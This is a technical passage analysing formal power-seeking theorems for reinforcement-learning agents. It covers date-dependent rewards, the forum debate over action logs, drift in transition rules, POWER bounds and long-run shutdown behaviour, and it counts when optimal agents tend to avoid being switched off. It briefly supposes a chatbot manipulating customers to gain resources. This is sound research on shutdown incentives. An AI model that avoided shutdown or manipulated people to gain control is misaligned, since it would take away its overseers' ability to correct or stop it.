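An agent chooses between two doors, one leading to a garden and the other to a cellar, and a coin toss decides which is which. (This example and the calculations in the rest of the section are worked out here from the published definitions.) The agent stays in the room it enters, and the two rooms' rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that sees the result of the toss can pick the better room and gets 2/3 per step on average, while one that doesn't see it gets 1/2 because both doors offer the same gamble. The transition rule on pairs of state and time is identical in the two cases, so applying a theorem to that rule would count options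 that the uninformed agent doesn't have.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the agent in such a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has to rely on its history of actions and observations. It gives the example of an online shop that can see what is in a customer's basket but not the customer's age.

Researchers have studied two kinds of hidden regime. *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies a problem in which the true MDP is one of a finite list and never changes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a "hidden-mode" model, which it credits to Choi and colleagues, in which the environment switches at random among a few MDPs and the agent can only estimate which one is active. Both are special cases of a POMDP.

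The usual remedy is to include the agent's beliefs in the state. This makes the problem fully observable again, but even with two regimes there are infinitely many possible beliefs, since the probability of the first can be any number from 0 to 1. It also adds some odd goals, since an arbitrary reward function over such states could reward the agent for being unsure which regime it is in.

The same problem arises when the transition function changes on a schedule but the agent cannot tell the time. The time-stamped model then describes the environment correctly but overstates what the agent can do.

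### Goals that depend on the date

Adding an observed clock also enlarges the set of possible reward functions. A reward function on time-stamped states assigns a number to each pair (s, t), so it can give a reward for being in a room on Monday but not on Tuesday. The original reward functions are the special case in which each state's reward is the same at all times. Similarly, a relabelling of time-stamped states can swap two rooms on Monday only, rather than every day.

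Suppose an agent first presses a button that either turns it off or leaves it on. Ten equally weighted steps follow. If the agent is off, it spends them in the state "off". If it is on, it picks room A or room B at the first step and is then locked in. Under fixed rules, this has the same structure as the Pac-Man table, with one possible outcome if the agent is off and two if it is on. Staying on is better in four of the six ways to assign the rewards 10, 8 and 0 to these outcomes.

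Now the rules change once, between steps 5 and 6, when the floor carries an agent in A to B and an agent in B to A. Every agent that stays on therefore spends five steps in each room, whichever it picked. Its total reward is five times the sum of the rewards for A and B, while the total for choosing "off" is ten times the reward for "off".

| Reward of "off" | Total if off | Total if on | Better choice |
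|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 40 | off |
| 8 | 80 | 50 | off |
| 0 | 0 | 90 | on |

Each row covers two of the six variants, so shutdown is now better in four. With rewards 10, 2 and 0, staying on would still be better in four. No "most" inequality holds in either direction, because some orbits favour shutdown and others favour staying on.

If rewards can depend on the date, the guarantee holds again. The plans "A, then B" and "B, then A" share no room-and-date pair. For either plan, a relabelling can swap "off" on each date with the room the plan occupies then. The "on" button therefore leads to two copies of "off", so in every orbit staying on is better at least twice as often as switching off. With independent uniform rewards, the chance that staying on is better is exactly 2/3, because each of the three plans' totals is a sum of ten random numbers and is equally likely to be the largest.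 If the uniform rewards do not depend on the date, the chance is 1/2.

Both calculations use the same environment. The set of goals that ignore the date fails the second condition in Turner and Tadepalli's definition of retargetability, which requires each permuted goal to be in the allowed set. Swapping "off" with A for the first five steps and with B for the last five turns a goal that ignores the date into one that depends on it, which is outside that set.

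Choosing a distribution D that gives all its weight to reward functions that ignore the date doesn't get around this. The 2021 results allow that choice, since they hold for any distribution over bounded reward functions, but "most" refers to the orbit of D. On time-stamped states, that orbit consists largely of distributions over goals that do depend on the date, so the theorem would be true of the orbit but provide little information about D itself.

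### Ten steps with the rooms unlocked

Date-dependent goals can also strengthen an existing tendency. Suppose the two rooms are unlocked and the moving floor is removed, so that an agent that is on can choose A or B at every step by pressing one of two buttons. If the agent is off, the buttons do nothing. Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

When rewards don't depend on time, the only plans that can be uniquely best for a running agent are always choosing room A and always choosing room B. Staying on is better than shutting down unless "off" has the highest of the three rewards, so the probability that staying on is better is 2/3. When every room gets a new reward at each step, any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of rooms can be uniquely best.

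The average best value is the same in both cases. At each step the agent gets the larger of two uniform random numbers, whose mean is 2/3, and "off" gives 1/2 on average. POWER is an average of attainable value, so it is the same with 2 plans as with 1,024.

The probability that staying on is optimal does change. At each step, the better room's advantage over "off" has mean 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 and variance 1/18 + 1/12 = 5/36. Over ten independent steps, the total advantage has mean 10/6 and standard deviation √(50/36), or about 1.18. The mean is therefore √2 standard deviations above zero, so under the normal approximation the total advantage is positive with probability about 0.92.

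Over H steps the distance is √(H/5) standard deviations, so the chance is about 0.98 at twenty steps and approaches 1 as H grows. If the rewards don't depend on the time step, the chance is 2/3 at every horizon, because the agent compares the same three numbers at every step. If the goal depends on time only through whether step 5 has passed, there are two independent comparisons and four possible best plans, and the chance is exactly 11/15, or about 0.73.

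The figure of 0.92 assumes independent uniform rewards, and the guarantee for every orbit is weaker. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for being in one particular state at one particular step, and nothing otherwise, has 30 variants, of which 10 place the reward in "off" and 20 place it in one of the two rooms. Staying on is better in exactly two thirds of the variants, as it was without a clock. The 1,024 plans don't produce odds of 1,024 to 1 because they overlap. For example, two plans that differ only at step 7 share nine of their ten rewards.

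### The blog that no one reads

If adding a clock to the state can change the count, adding other things might too. A forum commenter named Ofer raised this objection to the original theorems, which Turner quotes in the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, so the graph becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state has equally good prospects on average, and POWER is the same in all of them. Ofer concludes that POWER depends on arbitrary modelling choices unless the reward distribution is chosen carefully.

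Turner replies that the modeller doesn't have this freedom. An agent's policy maps observations to actions, and the way its builders encode the two defines an interface with the world. That interface and the task's dynamics determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, for example, the encoding does not split the ghost's "game over" screen into an astronomical number of different states. Turner accepts that if it did, optimal policies would tend to die at once, because death would offer so many states to end up in.

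Another commenter, Adam, agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument only moved the subjectivity to the choice of interface. Someone could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and "live happily ever after". Going right would then no longer seek power. Turner answered that the encoding need not be unique. To predict what agents will do, one can consider the encodings that builders might use, fix a distribution over goals for each, and see what the theorems imply. Turner found it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim that this is so.

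Ofer then narrowed the objection to exclude agents that can lose their influence over the environment, because the graph is then not a regular tree. Ofer's example of a case where the objection might still apply was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Turner agreed that POWER is constant there but saw no problem, because most goals over that text give no reason to prefer one message to another. Ofer objected that a capable chatbot might manipulate or "hack" the customer to gain control of resources. In Turner's view, this implicitly replaces the model of the text with a model of the wider world. If people can interfere with the agent or switch it off, the wider model must include that, and its graph is no longer regular.

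Ofer and Turner did not settle their disagreement. Ofer imagined a state that records the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the agent's text magically appears at each step. Turner maintained that if nothing in that world can affect the agent's ability to produce text, the structure is the same as writing strings into a list, however complicated the world looks.

An action log need not be as artificial as the blog suggests. In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, a later post from 2021, Turner observes that a world with time-reversible dynamics is nearly equivalent to one with an action log if the agent can see all of it. Each history of actions leads to a different state of the world, so the state records which actions the agent took. Turner adds that this no longer holds when the agent sees only part of the world.

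### What a clock adds and what a log adds

Adding time to the state doesn't by itself produce Ofer's tree, because different paths can still lead to the same state. In the unlocked rooms, an agent that went A, B, A and one that went B, B, A are both in the state (A, 3). More importantly, an agent that is off has only one possible state at each time step, whatever actions it takes.

Recording the whole sequence of past states distinguishes the paths a running agent can take, but a shut-down agent still has only one path, so the imbalance between them becomes much larger. Turner's later post describes an agent that looks at a 100-by-100 image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. Flipping the first pixel at the start "kills" the agent and leaves one possible sequence of images, while starting with the second pixel leaves 10¹⁹⁶. If a goal assigns a separate utility to each whole sequence,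 at least 10¹⁹⁶ in every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 of its variants favour staying alive or are indifferent.

The balance returns only when the record includes actions whose only effect is to be recorded. A log of button presses keeps branching after shutdown, so the ten steps produce 1,024 logs after each of the two initial choices. Every goal that favours staying on then has a counterpart that favours "off".

The table below compares the possibilities for the unlocked rooms. The third column assumes independent uniform rewards or utilities. The last column gives the odds in favour of staying on, which hold in every orbit, ignoring ties.

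| What a goal can tell apart | Numbers to permute | Chance that staying on is better | Guaranteed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 3 | 2/3 | 2 to 1 |
| States before and after step 5 | 6 | 11/15 | 2 to 1 |
| States on each date | 30 | about 0.92 | 2 to 1 |
| Whole sequences of states | 1,025 | 1,024/1,025 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Whole sequences of button presses | 2,048 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |

The agent has the same physical abilities in every row, and only its goals differ. In the later post, Turner describes convergence on power as moderate for rewards over states, strong for utilities over observation histories, and absent for utilities over histories that include actions. For date-dependent rewards, convergence falls between moderate and strong when measured by probability, but in the worst orbit it is no stronger than for ordinary rewards.

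Turner's answer to Ofer also implies that the time-stamped model is the right one when the agent's input includes the date. The agent's states are then the pairs (s, t), and its transition function is T*. This MDP stays fixed even though the environment changes from day to day, and the 2021 theorems apply to it unchanged if there is a deadline or a repeating schedule. If the input omits the date and nothing else reveals it, the agent faces a partially observable problem, and those theorems do not apply.

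Adam's objection also applies here. Adding a clock to the agent's screen does not change what an agent in the unlocked rooms can do, but if we count all reward functions over the new input, the probability that staying on is optimal rises from 2/3 to 0.92. Turner considers this kind of dependence appropriate, because the encoding determines which reward functions a designer can express. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't show that designers will use the additional reward functions. Thorstad's Dreamland objection raises a similar doubt about counting states.

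Ofer thought uniformly sampled reward functions are the wrong ones to consider, and that something like Occam's razor should favour simpler goals. In the unlocked rooms, a goal that ignores the date takes three numbers to specify, and an arbitrary date-dependent one takes thirty. Weighting goals by simplicity would probably bring the figure back down towards 2/3, though by how much depends on the weighting.

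## How much drift the required symmetry can tolerate

Adding time to the state turns a changing environment into a fixed one, but it does not make that environment symmetric. The copy condition requires an exact match between two sets of options, and changing rules can easily spoil it, just as irregular randomness can under fixed rules. Some kinds of drift leave the symmetry intact. Others break it at any size, although the agent's typical behaviour may hardly change. (Calculations without a named source are new here and follow from the published definitions.)

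### Drift in both branches and drift in one

A relabelling reorders the entries of an outcome lottery without changing their values, so two lotteries can match only if they contain the same numbers in some order. The lottery (1, 0, 0) matches (0, 1, 0), but no relabelling turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.99, 0.01).

Suppose a robot will be in one of five places at a deadline. Outcome 1 is shutdown in its dock. Outcomes 2 and 3 are rooms where it can keep working, and outcomes 4 and 5 are ditches, which it can reach only by accident. On a level floor, the robot gets whichever of the first three outcomes it chooses. The set of room outcomes contains two copies of the shutdown outcome, so by the exact theorem for option sets, in every orbit at least twice as many reward functions favour ending in a room as favour shutdown.

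Now the floor tilts. If it tilts everywhere, the robot slides into a ditch with probability ε whatever it chooses, and each ditch is equally likely. Its three lotteries become

(1 − ε, 0, 0, ε/2, ε/2) for shutdown,
(0, 1 − ε, 0, ε/2, ε/2) for the first room,
(0, 0, 1 − ε, ε/2, ε/2) for the second room.

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 exchanges the first two lotteries and leaves the third unchanged. For the other room, swapping outcomes 1 and 3 exchanges the first and third lotteries and leaves the second unchanged. Both copies therefore remain, and the odds stay two to one, however large the tilt is. The tilt may vary from day to day, provided that it affects all three choices alike on each day. In general, drift preserves the copy condition when the relabelling that matched the two branches also matches their new rules at every step.

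If only the floor between the dock and the rooms tilts, shutdown still has the lottery (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but the other two lotteries each have three non-zero entries. Relabelling can no longer match shutdown's lottery to either of the others, whether ε is 0.001 or 0.5.

Drift in one branch does not always break the symmetry. If a third room opens, the old copies are still there and staying alive gains an option. If the corridor to one room now leads to a different room, the new lottery is a relabelled version of the old one. But a change in probabilities that affects only one branch will normally leave the two branches with different probabilities.

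### A leak that reverses the count

Both the copy condition and the conclusion fail here. The first failure does not imply the second, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A counterexample to the conclusion is the reward function that is 0 on one outcome and 1 on the other four. Its orbit has five members, one for each position of the 0. When the tilt affects only the two live options, the values are as follows.

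| Outcome worth 0 | Value of shutdown | Value of the better live option | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 0 | 1 | live |
| 2 (first room) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 3 (second room) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 4 (first ditch) | 1 | 1 − ε/2 | shut down |
| 5 (second ditch) | 1 | 1 − ε/2 | shut down |

For every ε above 0, two variants favour shutdown and one favours living, even though the robot still has two ways to live and only one way to shut down. The "most" inequality has to hold in every orbit, so it fails even in its weakest form.

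A leak on the shutdown side has a similar effect. Suppose the rooms are safe and only the dock tilts. There are five rewards that are 1 on a single outcome and 0 elsewhere. Shutdown is better when the 1 is on the dock or either ditch, and living is better when it is on either room. Shutdown is therefore better for three of the five rewards, for every ε strictly between 0 and 1.

In the table, an optimal agent shuts down to avoid a loss of ε/2, which is 0.005 when ε is 0.01. The Boltzmann agent that Turner and Tadepalli consider responds more gradually to differences in value. With the same rewards, it is more likely to choose one of the two live options than to shut down in all five variants, because a difference of ε/2 hardly changes the weight it gives each option and there are two live options but only one shutdown option.

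### Rewards with gaps between them

Under the counterexample's reward function, four of the five variants are ties on a level floor. The leak then breaks two of those ties in favour of shutdown. A simple fix is to require the values to be far enough apart.

Let w be the range of the reward function, its highest value minus its lowest, and suppose any two of its values differ by more than εw. If the robot prefers a room to the dock on a level floor, the room's reward is more than εw higher. The leak can lower the value of heading for that room by at most εw, because it moves probability ε to outcomes that are worse by at most w. So the leak doesn't change the robot's choice from living to shutdown under any permutation of the rewards, and by the same argument it doesn't change the choice from shutdown to living.

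With five reward values, the condition requires ε to be below 1/4. For example, the rewards 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 have 120 permutations. At ε = 0.1, living is optimal in 80 of them and shutdown in 40, the same counts as at ε = 0.

The majority can reverse even when no two rewards are equal. With rewards of 0, 0.997, 0.998, 0.999 and 1, 80 of the 120 variants also favour living on a level floor, and 40 favour shutdown. At ε = 0.1, 72 favour shutdown and 48 favour living. The 48 variants that put the 0 on a ditch all favour shutdown, the 24 that put it on the dock all favour living, and the 48 that put it on a room divide evenly.

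How much this matters depends on how common such reward functions are. If the five rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that living is optimal is easy to calculate. Living has some value v between 0 and 1, and the dock's reward, which is independent of v, falls below it with probability v. The chance is therefore the average of v:

(1 − ε) × 2/3 + ε × 1/2 = 2/3 − ε/6.

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.65, compared with 0.667 on a level floor. A small leak destroys the guarantee for every orbit at once but barely changes the tendency for randomly drawn rewards. Which fact matters more depends on whether designers tend to write rewards with many equal values, and they often do. A reward of 1 everywhere except for a penalty in one bad state is a natural choice, and it is the reward in the counterexample.

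### Approximate copies

The same reasoning gives a modest version of the result on "almost similar" sets that Turner and colleagues leave to future work. Say that B contains a copy of A *up to η* when some relabelling φ, made up of swaps, takes every lottery in A to within L1 distance η of some lottery in B. (The L1 distance between two lotteries is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.) Consider an optimal agent choosing between A and B, with a reward function of range w. Then in every orbit:

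*At least as many variants favour B as favour A by more than ηw.*

Two lotteries at L1 distance η have expected rewards that differ by at most ηw/2. Suppose the best lottery in A beats the best in B by more than ηw. After relabelling the rewards by φ, the best value in B is at most ηw/2 below the old best value in A, and the best value in A is at most ηw/2 above the old best value in B. These errors total at most ηw, which is less than the original margin, so the best lottery in B now beats the best in A. As in the exact proof, different variants have different partners.

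When η = 0, this is the original inequality. In the robot example, η is 2ε because the leak takes ε from one entry and adds ε to others. If the dock leaks with probability α and the rooms with probability β, η is 2|α − β|. Since η depends only on the difference between the branches, drift common to both leaves the original inequality unchanged.

The result has to exclude weak preferences for A, because the variants that favour shutdown in the counterexample do so by only ε/2. It is best suited to settings where small differences in reward do not matter in practice.

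Gunter and colleagues measure approximate sameness differently, using a bisimulation metric. Two states are close when their rewards are close and each action leads from them to similar states with similar probabilities. The proof starts from an environment in which every policy within a certain tolerance of optimal reaches shutdown within N steps on average. It shows that in any sufficiently similar environment, policies within half that tolerance reach shutdown within N + 1 steps, provided that no other state in the new environment closely resembles shutdown.

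Without that proviso, an arbitrarily small change can undo the result. Their example adds a state that closely resembles shutdown, with almost no reward and a small probability of escape at each step. All routes to shutdown now lead to this state instead, so near-optimal policies "play dead" there and never shut down. As in the leak example, the property depends on an exact value, here an escape probability of zero, and fails when the value is only approximate.

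The metric compares rewards as well as transitions, so it suits an agent whose reward function is known. Permuting the rewards changes the distances, so two environments that are close under one reward function in an orbit may be far apart under another. Gunter and colleagues also warn that a change may have to be extremely small to count as "sufficiently" small.

### How far POWER can move

Optimal choices can flip after a tiny change, but POWER cannot, because it averages values and values respond gradually. Suppose that at every time t, for every state and action, the next-state distribution under T_t is within L1 distance ε of the one under a fixed T, and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then drift changes the POWER of any state by at most

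ε / (2(1 − γ)).

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Run the same policy from the same state under T and under the drifting rules. Each step adds at most ε to the L1 distance between the two distributions over states and does not enlarge the distance already there. After t steps the distance is at most tε.
2. With rewards between 0 and 1, expected rewards at step t differ by at most half of that, tε/2.
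3. Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all t gives a difference in value of at most γε/(2(1 − γ)²). This holds for every policy, including those that depend on time, so it also holds for the best attainable value.
4. POWER multiplies value by (1 − γ)/γ, which leaves ε/(2(1 − γ)). Averaging over reward functions cannot increase the difference.

Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, proved a closely related theorem about replacing one fixed transition function with another. The optimal value changes by at most γ‖g‖/(1 − γ)² times the L1 distance between the two functions, where ‖g‖ is the largest absolute reward (they use costs, which makes no difference here). Shifting rewards from [0, 1] to [−1/2, 1/2] halves ‖g‖ and leaves every difference in value unchanged. With this shift and the conversion to POWER, their bound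 is the same as the one above. Unlike the earlier bound they improved on, it doesn't grow with the number of states.

The paper also covers environments whose rules keep changing but eventually stay within ε of a base MDP. It defines the optimal value at time t as if the rules at t stayed in force forever. But an agent that knows the schedule of changes faces the whole sequence of rules, so analyzing its POWER requires the step-by-step argument.

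In the small environment with two rooms and an "off" state, R1 has a POWER of 2/3 and "off" has a POWER of 1/2 when rewards are independent and uniform, a gap of 1/6. At γ = 0.9, drift can move each figure by at most 5ε. Even if both move towards each other, R1 is guaranteed to keep the higher POWER as long as 10ε is below 1/6, or ε is below 1/60. This means that drift can redirect fewer than one transition in 120. If "off" stays inescapable, its POWER remains exactly 1/2 and the limit doubles to one in 60.

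The same bound gives an approximate version of Proposition 6.6, which compares the POWER of two states. Suppose that under T the options at s contain a copy of those at s', and that the transition function then drifts from T by at most ε. Within an orbit, each distribution that gives s' more POWER than s by a margin above 2ε/(1 − γ) can be paired with a different distribution that gives s more POWER than s'. Distributions that favour s' by a smaller margin may have no such partner. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.005, the threshold is 0.1.

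Csáji and Monostori's experiments suggest that changes in transitions can hurt a learning agent much more than changes in costs. They trained an agent with SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, in 1,000 random gridworlds for each setting. Its average total cost (negative values are gains) was −55.5 in stable worlds. At the largest setting for variation, it was −6.8 when only the costs varied and 46.0 when only the transitions did. One possible reason they give is that the agent loses control over events because it can no longer predict what its actions will do. The POWER bound doesn't account for learning, so an agent that has to discover the drift for itself may lose more than the bound allows.

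### Far-sighted agents

The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. When rewards are between 0 and 1, POWER is too, so the bound is useless once ε exceeds 2(1 − γ). For γ = 0.999, that threshold is 0.002.

Some of this is an artefact of the proof. Adding ε at every step eventually counts more probability as redirected than there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct the standard version of the argument by tracking how much the two distributions overlap. After t steps, they still share at least (1 − ε/2)^t of their probability. Lobel and Parr compare one policy in two fixed MDPs, but the overlap argument works one step at a time and so extends to drifting rules. For POWER it gives

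ε / (2(1 − γ) + γε).

This bound never exceeds 1, but it approaches 1 as γ does, for any positive ε. Lobel and Parr show that no sharper formula in the same terms is possible by constructing a pair of environments that reach the bound. In one, the agent stays forever in a state worth 1. In the other, it has probability ε/2 at each step of moving permanently to a state worth 0, so given enough time it will almost certainly end up there. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result in arguing that better guarantees for learned simulators must come from a better training objective rather than a tighter analysis.

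That pair of environments uses a single, badly placed reward function. The loss is smaller when rewards are drawn at random. For example, suppose an agent in the right room falls into "off" with probability 0.005 at each step, which corresponds to ε = 0.01, and stays there. Before that, it collects the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. Afterwards, it collects a reward that averages 1/2. The table compares the two bounds with the actual result.

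| γ | Simple bound on the change | Tighter bound | Actual POWER of R1 (0.667 without the leak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.659 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.611 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.528 |
| 0.9999 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.503 |

At γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss six times the actual one. But the decline at high γ is real. A leak of one in 200 removes nearly all of the right room's advantage for a sufficiently patient agent, because such an agent cares mostly about the time after the fall. The advantage shrinks towards zero without changing sign. (The results for γ = 1 itself look only at the long run and raise separate problems.)

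Small differences in POWER are even more fragile. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the simple bound to guarantee that drift preserves their order, ε/(1 − γ) must be smaller than this difference, so ε must be below (1 − γ)². That is 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore most useful at moderate discount rates, for large, hard-to-reverse differences such as the one between working and being shut down.

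### Slow drift and local drift

So far the rules have stayed within ε of a fixed T, but real drift may not stay near any fixed function. Csáji and Monostori list environments with unbounded drift among the problems for future work. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) instead measure change with a "variation budget", the sum of the sizes of all changes from one step to the next. One of their examples is a data-centre scheduler that has to adapt to electricity prices and the weather.

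If the budget for transitions, measured in L1 distance, is B over the whole future, every T_t lies within B of T_0. The POWER bound then applies with B in place of ε. If the rules may move by up to δ at every step forever, B is infinite, but discounting still limits the effect. After i steps the rules can differ from T_0 by at most iδ, and repeating the derivation gives a change in POWER of at most

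γδ / (2(1 − γ)²).

At γ = 0.9 this is 45δ. When both R1 and "off" can drift, R1 is certain to keep its lead only if δ is below 1/540. A step-to-step change that small would be hard to notice, yet after 540 steps the rules could be at L1 distance 1 from the original rules. R1 keeps its lead at time 0 only because an agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to events that far ahead. An agent still in the environment at step 540 faces new rules, and the calculation must be redone from that step.

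All these bounds use the largest change anywhere in the environment, so they can be far too pessimistic. In *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020) prove a local version for pairs of fixed MDPs. In their bound, a change in a transition counts only to the extent that the agent can reach it, discounted by how long that takes, and is weighted by the value of the next states it affects. If the left room's rules change completely while the agent is confined to the right room, the agent's POWER does not change.

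This locality helps show that one state's POWER is stable, but it helps less when comparing two branches. An agent at the fork can still reach both rooms, so a change in the left room alone alters only one side of the comparison.

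## Long-run behaviour and shutdown when the dynamics do not settle

The bounds on POWER weaken as γ approaches 1, but the 2021 result about shutdown concerns agents at that limit, which care only about their average reward over an endless future. The result therefore depends on the rules at arbitrarily late dates. (Calculations without a named source are again worked out here.)

### How the shutdown argument uses fixed rules

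To prove Corollary 6.14, Turner and colleagues put the distribution e(off) in one set and all the other recurrent state distributions in a second set. Suppose the agent can settle either in "off" or in another 1-cycle, room A. Swapping "off" with A turns e(off) into e(A), so the second set contains a copy of the first. Theorem 6.13 also restricts how the two sets may overlap with the remaining distributions, but there are none because the two sets already include every distribution. Average-optimal agents therefore tend to end up outside "off", and because "off" is permanent, they tend never to enter it.

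Each ingredient relies on fixed rules. They guarantee that the recurrent distributions exist, because a ratio of polynomials in γ that stays between 0 and 1 cannot oscillate as γ approaches 1. They also mean that an agent that can stay in a 1-cycle for one step can stay there forever. If the rules change, the agent may be able to stay in a room or a terminal state today but not tomorrow.

An average-optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent waits in a lobby, where it gets reward 0 per step. If it takes the lift at time t, it reaches a room with reward 1 per step with probability 1 − 1/(t + 1), and otherwise a cellar with reward 0. It can't leave either one. Leaving the lobby later always raises the expected average reward, which can get arbitrarily close to 1, but never leaving earns 0, so no policy is optimal. The existence proof by Chen and Allen covers discounted reward, where waiting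 reduces the value of reaching the room. *Nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes with Borel state space* (2000) gives conditions under which optimal or near-optimal policies exist for average reward.

Average reward also does not depend on decisions in any finite period, as Cao (2015) points out in *Optimization of Average Rewards of Time Nonhomogeneous Markov Chains*. Wachs, Schochetman and Smith add in *Average Optimality in Nonhomogeneous Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* that a plan can begin badly, improve later and still be average-optimal. This does not weaken the shutdown argument when the rules are fixed, because no later decision can undo entering a terminal state, but entering one might be reversible if the rules change.

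### Rules that repeat or stop changing

If the rules repeat every N steps, adding the position in the cycle (the phase) to the state gives a finite MDP with fixed rules, and the long-run distributions exist again. Corollary 6.14 still doesn't apply directly, because the phase advances at every step, so no pair of state and phase is a 1-cycle. An agent that is off spends 1/N of its time in each of (off, 0), (off, 1) and so on. If a live agent can follow a fixed route that repeats every N steps, swapping "off" at each phase with the room on the route at that phase turns the shutdown distribution into the route's distribution, and Theorem 6.13 gives the same conclusion as before.

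The goals in that count may depend on the phase. For goals that do not, the same argument works if the agent can stay in one room throughout the cycle. If a tide moves every live agent back and forth between rooms A and B, staying alive yields the average of the two rooms' rewards. As with the moving floor, no "most" inequality then holds in either direction.

If the rules change for the last time at date k, the rewards the agent earns before k don't affect its long-run average reward. Its earlier choices affect that average only by determining its state at k. When transitions are deterministic, its long-run options are the recurrent distributions it can attain under the final rules from the states it can reach by k. The corollary's argument applies to this finite set.

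In the yard example, an average-reward agent goes right in 18 of the 24 cases, whether the gates open at time 3 or at time 3 million. But the final graph alone does not always determine an agent's long-run options. If builders brick up the door to the right room at date k in the small two-room environment, an agent that has gone through by then keeps R1 and R2 as long-run options, even though the final graph has no path to them from the start.

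When the rules approach a limit without reaching it, an agent may escape from a state that is terminal under the limiting rules. Suppose the probability of escaping from "off" at step t shrinks towards 0, so that "off" is terminal in the limit. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)², an agent that is off at t = 1 stays off forever with probability 1/2. If it is 1/(t + 1), the agent is still off after n steps with probability 1/(n + 1), so it eventually escapes with probability 1. The limiting rules are the same, but the outcomes differ because the escape probabilities have a finite sum only in the first case. The sum is also finite if the probabilities shrink geometrically. Federgruen and Schweitzer, in *Nonstationary Markov Decision Problems with Converging Parameters*, analyse products of transition matrices that converge in this way.

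### Restarts and collapsing options

Suppose an operator always restarts the machine at date r, and the agent then has every long-run option it would have had by staying on. Shutting down therefore leads to the same set of long-run distributions as staying on. The two choices are equally good in the long run under every reward function, however late the restart is, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

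Small changes to the restart can break this tie. Suppose the operator restarts the machine only with probability q, and let V be the best average reward per step the agent can get while on. Shutting down is then worth qV + (1 − q)R(off), so the advantage of staying on is (1 − q)(V − R(off)), which has the same sign for every q below 1. If the rewards 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to "off" and two rooms, staying on is better in four of the six variants even if the machine stays off after only one shutdown in a million, though the advantage is then at most 0.00001 per step. If the restart is certain but the operator first closes one of the rooms, staying on is better in three variants and equal in the other three.

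Average reward also misses a preference here that appears under discounting. At any γ below 1, the r steps spent off carry some weight, so the agent prefers to stay on whenever V exceeds R(off), which is again true in four of the six variants. Wachs and colleagues recover such preferences without discounting by looking for average-optimal plans that are also "efficient", meaning that at every date no other plan reaches the same state with a higher total reward. In the restart example, this breaks the tie in favour of staying on in the same four variants.

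The conclusion also disappears if shutdown is permanent but the alternatives to it don't last. Suppose that at date k every live agent falls into the same basement and stays there. The long-run options are then "off" and the basement. Swapping their rewards reverses any strict preference between them, so the strict preferences in each orbit split evenly. Corollary 6.14 still holds, but so does the reverse inequality. If the building instead loses power at date k, live agents end up off too, and every plan ties.

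The two kinds of change together can reverse the tendency. Suppose that at date k inspectors confine every running machine to the basement, restart every switched-off machine and let each restarted machine choose between two rooms. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the basement and the two rooms, and shutting down early is better in four of them. The counting argument is the same as before, but shutdown now leads to the larger set of options.

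### Blocks that double in length

So far the long-run averages have existed. Now suppose a live agent has no control over its location, and the environment keeps it in X for 1 step, in Y for 2, in X for 4, in Y for 8, and so on. Each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so the fraction of time the agent has spent in each state never converges.

| Steps so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
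|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in X | 1 | 1/3 | 5/7 | 1/3 | 21/31 | 1/3 |

The share is exactly 1/3 after every Y block and falls towards 2/3 after successive X blocks. Living therefore has no recurrent state distribution. One can still evaluate living by the lower limit of its average reward (the level the average keeps falling back to) or by the upper limit (the level it keeps climbing back to). The table gives both limits for the rewards 10, 5 and 0, with two variants in each row.

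| Reward of "off" | Average reward of living | Better by lower limit | Better by upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | swings between 1.67 and 3.33 | off | off |
| 5 | swings between 3.33 and 6.67 | off | live |
| 0 | swings between 6.67 and 8.33 | live | live |

Shutdown is better in four of the six variants by the lower limit and in two by the upper limit. With rewards of 10, 8 and 0 instead, shutdown is better in four variants by either limit, and with 10, 2 and 0, living is better in four by either limit. If the three rewards are independent and uniform, living is better with probability 4/9 by the lower limit and 5/9 by the upper, compared with 2/3 if the agent could settle in either living state.

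The literature leans towards the pessimistic choice. In *Long run control of nonhomogeneous Markov processes*, Stettner (2025) maximises the lower limit of average reward. Wachs and colleagues minimise the upper limit of average cost, which is equivalent when costs are negative rewards. In *Optimization of Average Rewards*, a book chapter on processes with several long-run classes, Cao assumes that the average converges but notes that the lower limit is the general definition. Under the lower-limit definition, an agent in the doubling example with rewards 10, 5 and 0 tends to shut down.

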